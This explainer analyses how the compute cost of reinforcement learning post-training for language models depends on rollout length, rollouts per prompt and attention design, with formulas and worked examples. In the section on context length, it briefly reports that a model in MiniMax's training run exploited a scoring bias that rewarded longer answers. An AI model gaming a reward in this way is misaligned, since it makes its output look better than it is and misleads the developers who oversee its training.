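# How the Compute Cost of Reinforcement Learning Post-Training Depends on Context Length and Rollout Count

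## What reinforcement learning post-training does and what its cost consists of

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training is a stage in training large language models. It follows pretraining, in which a model learns to continue existing text. During RL, the model writes many attempts at each of a large set of problems, a checker scores the attempts, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use RL above all to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The compute required depends mainly on the length of the attempts, the number of attempts per problem and the number of adjustments to the model.

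### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters and a thousand tokens are about 750 words. The reasoning a model writes before its answer also consists of tokens, even when the user never sees it.

The model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To write one token, a computer runs the text so far through the function, obtains a probability for every possible next token and draws one. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Some models use every parameter for every token, while those with a mixture-of-experts design use only a fraction of them. One example of this design is DeepSeek-V3, which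 the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model that the company built from V3, reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The amount of computation depends on the smaller number, called the active parameters (N).

Pretraining gives a model's parameters their first useful values. A training program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The text exists before training starts and supplies the correct next token at every position. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text contained 14.8 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

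A pretrained model can solve some hard problems some of the time, and further training on human-written solutions can improve it. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that such solutions are laborious to collect at scale, and that a model that imitates them can do no better than the people who wrote them. RL needs only problems whose answers a program can check. Their first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL, and its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer during training, although nobody had instructed it to reason at length. This growth matters as much to the cost of training as the higher score does, because the developer pays for every token.

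### One round of training

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides an open-source RL system into three parts. A generator runs the model on prompts, an environment scores the outputs, and a trainer computes new weights and sends them back to the generator. The unit passed between them is the rollout, which is one complete attempt by the model at one prompt, including its reasoning and any tool use. The environment can be very simple. For a maths problem it may only compare the final answer with a reference, while for a programming task it runs the code against a set of tests.

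Most models with publicly available weights are trained with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of training goes as follows.

1. The system draws a batch of prompts.
2. The model generates several rollouts for each prompt. Their number is the group size, G. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the rollouts differ. Each one ends when the model finishes or when it reaches the length cap, the maximum number of tokens a rollout may contain.
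3. The checker gives each rollout a reward, commonly 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Within each group, the program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the rollout's advantage.
5. The optimiser changes the weights. It raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, and a clipping rule limits how far one round can push.

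In symbols, with rᵢ for the reward of rollout i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so several thousand tokens of reasoning may share a single number as their only feedback.

Real runs differ widely in these settings. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, capped them at 1,024 tokens and updated the weights once after each round of generation. A year later *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts per round with 16 rollouts each and a cap of 20,480 tokens. It split those 8,192 rollouts into 16 portions and updated the weights after each portion. Reports do not always make clear whether a "step" is a round of generation or a weight update. The batch size in rollouts is the number of prompts per update (B) times the number of rollouts per prompt (G), which in the DAPO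 run was 32 × 16 = 512. The mean rollout length (L) is usually well below the cap.

GRPO uses a group of rollouts partly to save memory and computation. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates how good an attempt is by training a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which removes the second network but requires more rollouts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often take far more samples per prompt than other methods do, because a rollout's advantage is defined only relative to the others in its group. In DeepSeek's own comparison, on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so the argument for GRPO is largely that it needs no second network.

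### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the model generates eight rollouts for a maths problem and three are correct. Each correct rollout gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The advantage of each correct rollout is (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and that of each wrong one is (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. DAPO used rewards of +1 and −1, which would give the same advantages.

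| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

These figures use a standard deviation calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by G. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention. Software that divides by G − 1 would give +1.21 and −0.72 for three correct out of eight.

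When only one rollout in a group is correct, it gets a large advantage, but the prompt moves the weights less than one whose rollouts are evenly split between correct and incorrect. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average directions of the correct and the incorrect rollouts. The proof ignores clipping and the penalty that some versions of GRPO apply when the model drifts from a reference copy. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 when four rollouts are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all eight get the same reward.

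If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Because each reward minus the mean is zero, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Generating these rollouts still takes as much compute as generating any others of the same length.

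Groups in which all rollouts get the same result are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts agree is p^G + (1 − p)^G. If it solves a problem nine times in ten, all eight rollouts in a group of eight will agree 43% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that lists Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each over 64 attempts. Groups of four would give no signal on 59% of the problems, groups of eight on 44% and groups of 64 on 17%. The model had always or never succeeded on about 11% of the problems, and for these the formula predicts no signal at any group size. A developer who picks problems to suit the model should do better, but the right difficulty is hard to find and changes as the model improves. In one run by Chen and colleagues, on coding tasks with the model GLM-5, every rollout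 passed on 55% of the problems on average.

*SCOPD* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, reports a training run that did not change accuracy. The run sampled four answers per prompt and took about 30 hours to complete 2,500 steps on four graphics processors (GPUs). On more than half of the prompts, the starting model already got all four answers right. The researchers note that sampling more answers per prompt or using harder prompts could have produced more groups with both right and wrong answers, but would have required proportionally more compute per step.

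*DAPO* discards unanimous groups and generates more until the batch contains only mixed ones. This adds computation to each update, although the paper reports that its run reached the same performance sooner. It also argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because in a system that waits for every rollout to finish, the few longest rollouts largely determine how long generation takes. People use the word "cost" for both computation and time, but extra sampling can add computation while adding little time.

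### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

The basic measure of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The number of FLOPs a task requires does not depend on the hardware that runs it. For a language model, it can be estimated from the number of active parameters and the number of tokens.

A GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour. Ten GPUs occupied for a day make 240 GPU-hours, even if they spend half that time waiting. Utilisation links FLOP to GPU-hours. It is the number of useful operations the GPUs performed, as a share of the number they could have performed at peak speed in the same time.

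Dollar costs are calculated last and usually depend on an assumed price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip for the full training of that model, and multiplies them by a rental price of $2 an hour to reach $5.576 million. This total excludes salaries and failed experiments. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) started from an estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model and converted it into about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. The GPU-hours agree to within about a tenth, but the dollar figures differ by almost a factor of two. Nearly all of that gap comes from the hourly price, which is about $1.16 in the lower estimate.

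Compute is easier to estimate for pretraining because the data already exist. In RL, the dataset supplies only the prompts, and the model has to generate the responses. In each round of DAPO training, the model had to produce 8,192 rollouts before the first of 16 updates, which would be 168 million tokens if every rollout reached the length cap. An RL run therefore includes a great deal of inference, which is the use of a model to produce text, as well as learning. The two place different demands on the hardware because generation produces a rollout one token at a time, whereas the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together.

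Generation can take more GPUs than training. For a run on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model, Chen and colleagues assigned 192 GPUs to generation and 64 to training. The training GPUs still spent 30% of the time waiting for rollouts, and their utilisation was 10.5%. The system also discarded about 60% of the rollouts it started, mostly because it launched more than it needed and stopped once it had enough. Counting only the tokens used in training would leave out the compute used to generate the discarded rollouts.

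At first, few people had reason to care how much compute RL post-training used. Of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, all of post-training took 5,000, less than 0.2%. By June 2026, Chen and colleagues described scaling RL as enormously expensive, and rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens had become normal in their experiments. Developers do not always publish enough for an outsider to work out how much compute they used. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI's post on its reasoning model o1 and DeepSeek's first report on R1 had both concealed key technical details, though DeepSeek has since disclosed R1's GPU-hours. The questions here are how compute use changes when rollouts get longer or more numerous, and how closely an outsider can estimate it.

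## Estimating the computation of a run from its settings

Six numbers are enough for a first estimate of the computation in an RL run. Four of them give the number of tokens: update steps, prompts per step (B), rollouts per prompt (G) and mean rollout length (L). The other two are the number of active parameters (N) and the number of operations per parameter for each token (k).

FLOP = steps × B × G × L × N × k

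The formula works because most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying numbers by its weights, which takes the same amount of computation for every token. The formula leaves out attention, the comparison of each token with the earlier ones, which takes more computation as rollouts get longer. Entering DeepSeek-V3's total parameters instead of its active ones would make the estimate 18 times too high.

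### Where the multiplier comes from

In a forward pass, a token goes through the model from input to output. For each of its N active parameters, the model does one multiplication and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token. Generating a token takes one forward pass.

Learning from a token takes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the training objective. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows that the backward pass performs two multiplications for every weight matrix, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One gives the adjustment to the matrix's own weights, and the other produces the signal that the preceding layer needs to calculate its adjustments. The backward pass therefore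 takes 4N operations per token, which brings the total to 6N when added to the forward pass's 2N. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, likewise puts the ratio of backward to forward computation at 2 to 1 for most layers when batches are large.

Generation and learning together give k = 2 + 6 = 8. The trainer repeats the forward pass that the generator has already run on the same tokens, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer and generation software does not keep them. For a 64-layer model and a batch of four million tokens, these results take up about 84 terabytes of memory by the textbook's estimate. Trainers therefore often store only some of them and recalculate the rest, which can require up to about one more forward pass. The estimates below exclude this extra work.

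Other passes depend on the algorithm and the software. If GRPO includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before RL, the reference model also has to process every token, which adds 2N per token.

GRPO's clipping rule also needs the probability that the model gave each token when it generated the rollout. The generator calculates these probabilities during generation, but its software may use different precision from the trainer's and so produce slightly different values from the same weights. According to the documentation of verl, an open-source training framework, the trainer can either use the generator's values or recompute them in a separate forward pass, which adds another 2N FLOPs per token.

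nano-verl's *Recipe* gives timings for a run that did recompute them, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In each step the recomputation took 88 seconds and the update 286, a ratio of 1 to 3.25, close to the 1 to 3 that the operation counts predict. Generating the sequences took 247 seconds, although it needs about as many operations as the recomputation, because generation makes poorer use of the hardware.

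PPO's second network, the critic, needs its own forward and backward pass, which adds 6N if the critic is as large as the model. Scoring with a neural network adds another forward pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives the computation for each network separately, also using about 2 FLOP per parameter for each forward pass. The computation depends on each network's own parameter count, so a small reward model adds little.

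### A worked example

For example, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, might have 6.4 billion parameters and train for 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and an average of 8,000 tokens per rollout. Each step needs 2,048 rollouts, so the whole run needs about 2 million rollouts, or 1.64 × 10¹⁰ tokens. At k = 8, each token takes 5.12 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and the run takes about 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Generation accounts for 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP and learning for 6.3 × 10²⁰.

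| Change | G | L | Tokens | FLOP at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8,000 | 1.64 × 10¹⁰ | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Double the rollouts | 32 | 8,000 | 3.28 × 10¹⁰ | 1.68 × 10²¹ |
| Double the mean length | 16 | 16,000 | 3.28 × 10¹⁰ | 1.68 × 10²¹ |
| Double both | 32 | 16,000 | 6.55 × 10¹⁰ | 3.36 × 10²¹ |

By this formula, doubling the number of rollouts increases computation exactly as much as doubling their length. Adding the attention term would make the increase from longer rollouts somewhat larger. The developer sets G directly in a configuration file, but L depends on how much the model writes and usually changes during the run. Doubling the length cap doubles L only if the old cap was cutting off most of the rollouts. The right value for L is total tokens divided by total rollouts over the whole run, and a figure from the first or last step can be far from it.

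### Six, eight, ten or twelve

Published estimates for GRPO use values of k from 6 to 12. *BREAD* (2025) uses 6, counting one forward and one backward pass per rollout token. This omits 2N per token for the second forward pass when generation and training run separate ones, as they normally do.

Papers that use the same multiplier can count different work. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gets 8 by counting one forward, one backward and one reference pass, and 14 for PPO, where the critic adds 6. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) also uses 8, but counts generation and a full update, with no reference model. Two other papers use 10, and both count generation and the update. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts recomputed probabilities, while *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues,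 2026) counts a reference model instead.

A run that needs both extra passes takes 12N FLOP per token. For a model with 3.09 billion parameters, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a total of about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 10N and 5.3 × 10¹⁷ at 12N. The 10N figure is exact if each round of generation feeds a single update. In that case the weights have not changed since generation, so the update's own forward pass gives the probabilities that the clipping rule needs. *sGPO* (2026) lists passes that add up to 10N but uses 12N as a conservative upper bound.

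| Estimate | Work counted for GRPO | k | Worked example, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BREAD* | One forward pass, one backward pass | 6 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |
| *Neural Thickets* | One forward pass, reference, one backward pass | 8 | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* | Generation, update | 8 | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Shen and colleagues | Generation, reference, update | 10 | 1.05 × 10²¹ |
| Liu and colleagues | Generation, recomputed probabilities, update | 10 | 1.05 × 10²¹ |
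| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | Generation, reference, recomputed probabilities, update | 12 | 1.26 × 10²¹ |

Some of this spread reflects real differences between runs. Liu and colleagues switched off the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so their runs didn't need a reference pass. The rest is convention, and changing k from 6 to 12 affects the estimate as much as doubling the number of rollouts. For a GRPO run with few published details, 8 is a sensible minimum, and 10 is a better guess if the objective includes a reference penalty. Totals from two papers are comparable only after they are converted to the same k.

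The EU's AI Act ties some obligations to training compute, so regulators have also had to choose a convention for counting it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may omit the training of value functions, such as PPO's critic, and the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%. If a provider used k = 8 for a run that needed k = 12, the actual total would be 50% higher than the reported one, which is outside that margin even if the token count were exact.

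### Whether to count the prompt

The basic formula counts only what the model writes, but the model also has to read the prompt. Shen and colleagues, who trained small models to solve chess puzzles, include it. For every sampled response they add the length of the prompt to the length of the response, and they sum over all the samples:

FLOP = 10N × Σ (prompt tokens + response tokens)

Their group size was eight, so each prompt enters the sum eight times. Without a reference model, the factor of 10 becomes 8. The sum uses each sample's length instead of an assumed average, so calculating it requires the training logs. Liu and colleagues count only generated tokens.

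The sum counts the prompt once for every rollout, which matches what trainers usually do. According to *PrefixFlow* (2026), a standard trainer runs a full forward and backward pass over the prompt and response together for every rollout in the group. Generation software can instead process the prompt once and store the result for the whole group, in which case the sum slightly overstates the computation needed for generation.

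Whether to count prompt tokens matters little when responses are much longer than prompts, as they often are in maths and coding. A 200-token prompt would add 2.5% to the 8,000-token rollouts of the worked example. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, a GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model used 0.349 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for generation and 1.072 × 10¹⁸ for the updates. Dividing these by 2N and 6N respectively gives 43.6 million tokens generated and 44.7 million trained on. Prompts probably account for the difference of about 2%. Leaving them out is riskier when they contain long documents or examples. Some of Liu and colleagues' training data, for instance, consists of knowledge questions each preceded by five worked examples.

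### A real case: Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives most of the inputs needed to estimate the computation of a real run. Microsoft fine-tuned its model Phi-4 on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then added a short GRPO stage on maths problems to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Epoch AI estimated the computation in the GRPO stage as follows.

90 steps × 64 prompts × 8 rollouts × 10,000 tokens ≈ 460 million tokens

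460 million tokens × 14 billion parameters × 6 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Microsoft published the model's size, the group size, and the number of steps and prompts. According to its report, each step drew 64 problems, and the model trained on about 6,000 examples with eight responses each. These figures are consistent, since 90 steps of 64 problems make 5,760 examples.

The mean length of 10,000 tokens is a guess. Epoch AI took it from the visual midpoint of a graph in Microsoft's report and notes that the true average is unclear. The model could have written at most 1.46 billion tokens, 3.2 times the estimate, if all 46,080 rollouts had reached the length cap of 31,744 tokens.

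The multiplier of 6 is a rule of thumb from pretraining and leaves out generation. Including generation raises the multiplier, k, to 8 and the estimate to 5.2 × 10¹⁹. Microsoft's objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the version of the model that generated the rollouts. If the trainer ran a separate forward pass to get that version's probabilities, k would be 10 and the estimate 6.5 × 10¹⁹.

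The number of steps to count depends on whether the estimate is for the released weights or the whole run. Microsoft chose the checkpoint from step 90 for release because it had the best score on the 2024 AIME, but its graphs continue to step 125. If rollouts stayed about the same length, the whole run used at least 39% more computation than the first 90 steps.

Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage used less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute. The guesses hardly matter for this comparison. With k = 10 and every rollout at the cap, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, still well under 0.1% of pretraining. The same estimate would be a poor basis for saying that one RL method uses 30% less compute than another.

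### When generated and trained tokens differ

Multiplying everything by a single k assumes that the trainer learns from each generated token exactly once. Many runs break this assumption, and it is then safer to count the two kinds of work separately, as *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does:

FLOP = 2N × tokens sampled + 6N × tokens trained on

The short formula still works with several updates per round of generation if each update uses different rollouts. DAPO makes 16 updates per round, each on a different portion of the rollouts, so every token counts once. B is then the 32 prompts used in a single update. Setting B to the 512 prompts per round while still counting every update would overstate the computation by a factor of 16.

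Training on the same rollouts more than once changes the calculation. With K passes, generation takes 2N FLOP per token and learning takes 6N per pass, for a total of (2 + 6K)N per generated token. Suppose the worked example makes four passes over each batch. If "1,000 steps" means 1,000 updates, the model generates 250 batches and the run takes 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If it means 1,000 rounds of generation, the trainer makes 4,000 updates and the run takes 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, four times as much.

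In an article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil used a formula of this kind for DeepSeek-R1. He counted 8 FLOP per parameter per token for the first update after each round and 6 for each later update. Unlike the 8 derived above, his consists of 4 for generation, because attention requires an unusual amount of computation in that model, and 4 for the backward pass, with no second forward pass for the first update.

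Some methods also store old rollouts and train on them again in later rounds. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) compares such a method with ordinary GRPO at equal training computation, and notes that the replay method generates fewer tokens. Its total computation, including generation, is therefore lower than that of ordinary GRPO.

Discarded rollouts have the opposite effect, since they add computation to generation but not to learning. If the worked example generated twice as many rollouts as it trained on, generation would rise from 2.1 × 10²⁰ to 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the total would rise by a quarter. Chen and colleagues' system discarded about 60% of its rollouts in a run on Qwen3-235B, which would raise the computation per trained token from 8N to 11N if the discarded rollouts were as long as the others.

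The gap between the two counts can be much wider in tasks with many turns. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to serve simulated retail customers in conversations of up to 100 turns, and counted 2.49 billion tokens for generation and 0.108 billion for training, a ratio of 23 to 1. The two-term formula gives 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the run, 89% of it for generation. Multiplying the training tokens alone by 8N would give less than a sixth of that total, and using the generation tokens instead would give about 3.5 times the total.

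Discarding groups explains only a small part of this gap. The trainer dropped groups in which every rollout got the same reward, but it kept between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each batch, so discarding accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. The generation count also includes input tokens, and it averages about 156,000 tokens for each of the run's 16,000 rollouts. Most of those tokens are probably earlier parts of the conversation, counted again at every turn. Software that stores its earlier results would not have to process all of them again, so generation may have taken less computation than the count implies.

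The training term is probably also too high, though this matters less. The run used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Skipping the gradients for the frozen weights removes about half of the backward pass, so the training term should be closer to 4N than 6N. Correcting for this would lower the total by about 4%.

The European Commission tells providers that train a model on private synthetic text to count the computation used to generate it, including the text they discard. In its example, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 should count the computation for all 100. By the same reasoning, an RL run's total should include every rollout the model generated, but outsiders can rarely find out how many there were.

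## How computation grows with context length

Developers usually describe an RL run by its length cap, so a rollout in a "32K run" can contain up to 32,768 tokens. The compute required depends on how long the rollouts actually are, and attention makes it grow faster than linearly with their length.

### The cap and the actual length

A rollout that reaches the cap usually stops before the model has given a final answer, so the checker normally marks it wrong. At first, raising the cap changes only these truncated rollouts. If 5% of rollouts hit a cap of 16,384 tokens, doubling the cap can add at most 5% of 16,384 tokens, or 819, to the mean length. If the mean was 8,000 tokens, that is an increase of about 10%.

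MiniMax raised the cap on output length in stages when it trained its reasoning model M1, from 40K tokens to 48K, 56K, 64K, 72K and finally 80K (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). One sign that the model was ready for the next stage was that the 99th percentile of output lengths was approaching the cap. If 1% of rollouts hit the cap, raising it by 8,000 tokens immediately adds at most 80 tokens to the mean output length. Any larger increase in computation has to come later, as the model learns to write longer outputs.

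Models often learn to write more during RL. In a run by Chen and colleagues with a cap of 128K tokens, generation length grew so much that 3% to 8% of samples hit the cap. This is partly because longer reasoning solves more problems, and RL reinforces whatever solves problems. But length can also grow without any benefit. MiniMax found that the neural networks it used to score open-ended answers gave longer answers higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning. It had to monitor for this throughout training and recalibrate the scoring when the model began to exploit this bias.

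MiniMax also found that wrong answers lengthened much faster than correct ones as it raised the cap, and often reached the cap first. In some, the model repeated itself in a loop. The company therefore stopped any rollout once 3,000 consecutive tokens had each been given a probability above 0.99, which kept training stable and saved computation.

Developers can shorten rollouts by penalizing length in the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a length penalty for reasoning and agent tasks, which DeepSeek weakened for Speciale, an experimental variant meant to produce longer reasoning. The handling of hardware failures can also affect length. If a system restarts interrupted rollouts from the beginning, short rollouts are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write less. To avoid this, the system described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) saves every token as the model generates it, so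 an interrupted rollout can continue where it stopped.

### Deriving the attention term

The basic formula multiplies the number of tokens by the number of active parameters, so this parameter term grows linearly with rollout length. To add attention, we also need the model's number of layers and its width, d, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

In a standard dense model, each layer has about 12d² parameters, with 4d² in the attention matrices and 8d² in the rest of the layer. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 24d² FLOP per token per layer.

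Attention takes further operations that involve no parameters. In every layer, the model compares the current token with each earlier token, which takes d multiplications and d additions. The results determine how much weight each earlier token gets. The layer then adds up the earlier tokens' contributions according to these weights, which takes another 2d operations. For a token at position t, attention therefore takes about 4dt FLOP per layer. Dividing by the parameter term gives:

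attention FLOP / parameter FLOP = 4dt / 24d² = t / 6d

The attention and parameter terms are equal for the token at position 6d. Over a whole rollout of length L, the average position is L/2, so the attention total is L/(12d) times the parameter total, and the two are equal when L = 12d.

The ratio is the same during learning, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass for both terms. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for generating code, derives 6N FLOP per token for the parameters and 6dL per layer for attention, which gives the same L/12d. The full formula is therefore:

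FLOP = steps × B × G × L × N × k × (1 + L/12d)

The model in the worked example could have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, since 12 × 32 × 4,096² is about 6.4 billion parameters. Attention computation then equals the parameter term at position 24,576 for a single token, and at a length of 49,152 tokens for a whole rollout. Over a whole rollout, attention computation is 1/6 of the parameter term at 8K tokens, 2/3 at 32K and 8/3 at 128K. Going from 8K to 32K therefore multiplies the total computation by 4 × (5/3) / (7/6), or about 5.7. Going from 8K to 128K multiplies it by about 50, for 16 times as many tokens.

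Counting attention raises the compute for the run in the worked example, which has rollouts of 8,000 tokens, from 8.4 × 10²⁰ to about 9.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling the number of rollouts still doubles this total, but doubling their length multiplies it by 2.28.

### Uneven lengths and other conventions

The full formula assumes that all rollouts are equally long. Because attention compute grows with the square of length, a few very long rollouts can account for much of it. Suppose seven of the eight rollouts in the worked example have 4,000 tokens and the eighth has 36,000. The mean is still 8,000 and the parameter term does not change, but attention now adds 45% instead of 16%. Replacing the L in the brackets with the mean of the squared lengths divided by the mean length corrects for this. Few papers report enough data to calculate that value, so estimates based only on the mean length tend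 to be too low.

Other sources put the crossover at a different length. How To Scale Your Model gives a ratio of L/8d, so attention dominates beyond about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. The estimates differ partly because the textbook counts comparisons with later tokens as well as earlier ones. A language model never uses comparisons with later tokens, and software that skips them halves the attention term. The textbook also assumes 16d² parameters per layer, as in many current models, which makes attention relatively smaller. With 16d² parameters and the unused comparisons skipped, the crossover would be at 16d.

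For years, it was reasonable to leave attention out of compute estimates. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which introduced the rule of 6N FLOP per training token, worked mainly with contexts of 1,024 tokens. It calls the attention term relatively small when the model's width is greater than a twelfth of the context length. But at that threshold the attention term equals the 6N term, so the approximation is good only when the model is much wider. A width of 4,096 is 48 times the threshold for a context of 1,024 tokens, but only 1.5 times the threshold for 32,768 tokens.

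### Smaller models reach the crossover sooner

The attention term grows in proportion to a model's width, while the parameter term grows with the square of the width, so at the same rollout length attention takes up a larger share of compute in a smaller model. The table applies the formula to three standard dense models.

| Width | Layers | Parameters | Attention adds at 8K | At 32K | At 128K | Computation at 32K relative to 8K |
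|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 24 | 1.2 billion | 33% | 133% | 533% | 7.0 times |
| 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 17% | 67% | 267% | 5.7 times |
| 8,192 | 80 | 64 billion | 8% | 33% | 133% | 4.9 times |

The largest of these models takes 53 times as much computation per token as the smallest when rollouts are very short, but only about 20 times as much when rollouts are 128K tokens long. Training a small model still takes less computation, but the proportional saving shrinks as rollouts get longer.

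*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies small models, includes the attention term for this reason. Much published RL research also uses small models, because researchers can afford to train them, and often combines them with long rollouts. Estimates that leave out attention are least reliable for this combination.

### How the design of attention moves the crossover

Width is a good guide only for standard attention. Epoch AI estimates that during decoding, when the model generates tokens one at a time, attention becomes comparable to the parameter term at around 50,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B but around 5,000 in DeepSeek-V3. The Llama figure is close to 6d, since the model's width, d, is 8,192.

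The low figure for DeepSeek-V3 is a side effect of saving memory. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache, and DeepSeek-V3 compresses these results. The drawback, according to *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, is that this design compares lists of 576 numbers during decoding, while a more common design compares lists of 128. GLM-5's developers cut the number of parallel comparisons by a third and made each one larger during training, which reduced the computation for decoding without changing the computation for training.

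Generation and learning can therefore have different crossovers in the same model. During learning, DeepSeek-V3 can expand the compressed results and process them in the usual way. This is why Ege Erdil's estimate for Epoch AI raised only the figure for generation. He doubled it to 4 FLOP per parameter because the average rollout had about 4,000 tokens, which is near the crossover. But the crossover is a token position, and the average token in a 4,000-token rollout is only 2,000 tokens from the start. Attention would add about 40% at that position, which gives 2.8 FLOP per parameter and lowers his total from 8 to 6.8. Uneven rollout lengths would raise the figure, so the true value may well lie between the two estimates.

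M1 was designed to reduce the computation needed for long rollouts. Seven of every eight layers use lightning attention, a form of linear attention. These layers keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and update it with each new token, rather than comparing the new token with all the earlier ones. Their computation per token therefore stays the same as the context grows. Every eighth layer uses standard attention, so total computation still has a quadratic term, but it is an eighth of what it would be if all layers used standard attention.

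*MiniMax-M1* reports that the model uses less than half as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 64K tokens, and about a quarter as much to generate 100K. M1 has more active parameters than R1 (45.9 billion against 37 billion), so it doesn't have this advantage on short rollouts. The comparison also favours MiniMax because attention makes up so much of R1's computation.

MiniMax reports that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and cost $534,700 at rental prices, or a little over $2 for each of about 258,000 GPU-hours. Linear attention is part of the reason the cost was low, but the company also used a new RL algorithm, CISPO. In a separate test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched the performance of DAPO in half as many training steps. We cannot tell from the total cost how much each change saved.

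Sparse attention also reduces the quadratic term. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. The next table shows how each design would change the computation of the 6.4-billion-parameter model, excluding the indexer and the constant computation of the linear layers.

| Attention design | Attention adds at 8K | At 32K | At 128K | Computation at 128K relative to 8K |
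|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in every layer | 17% | 67% | 267% | 50 times |
| Standard in one layer out of eight | 2% | 8% | 33% | 21 times |
| Top 2,048 tokens only | 7% | 8% | 8% | 16 times |

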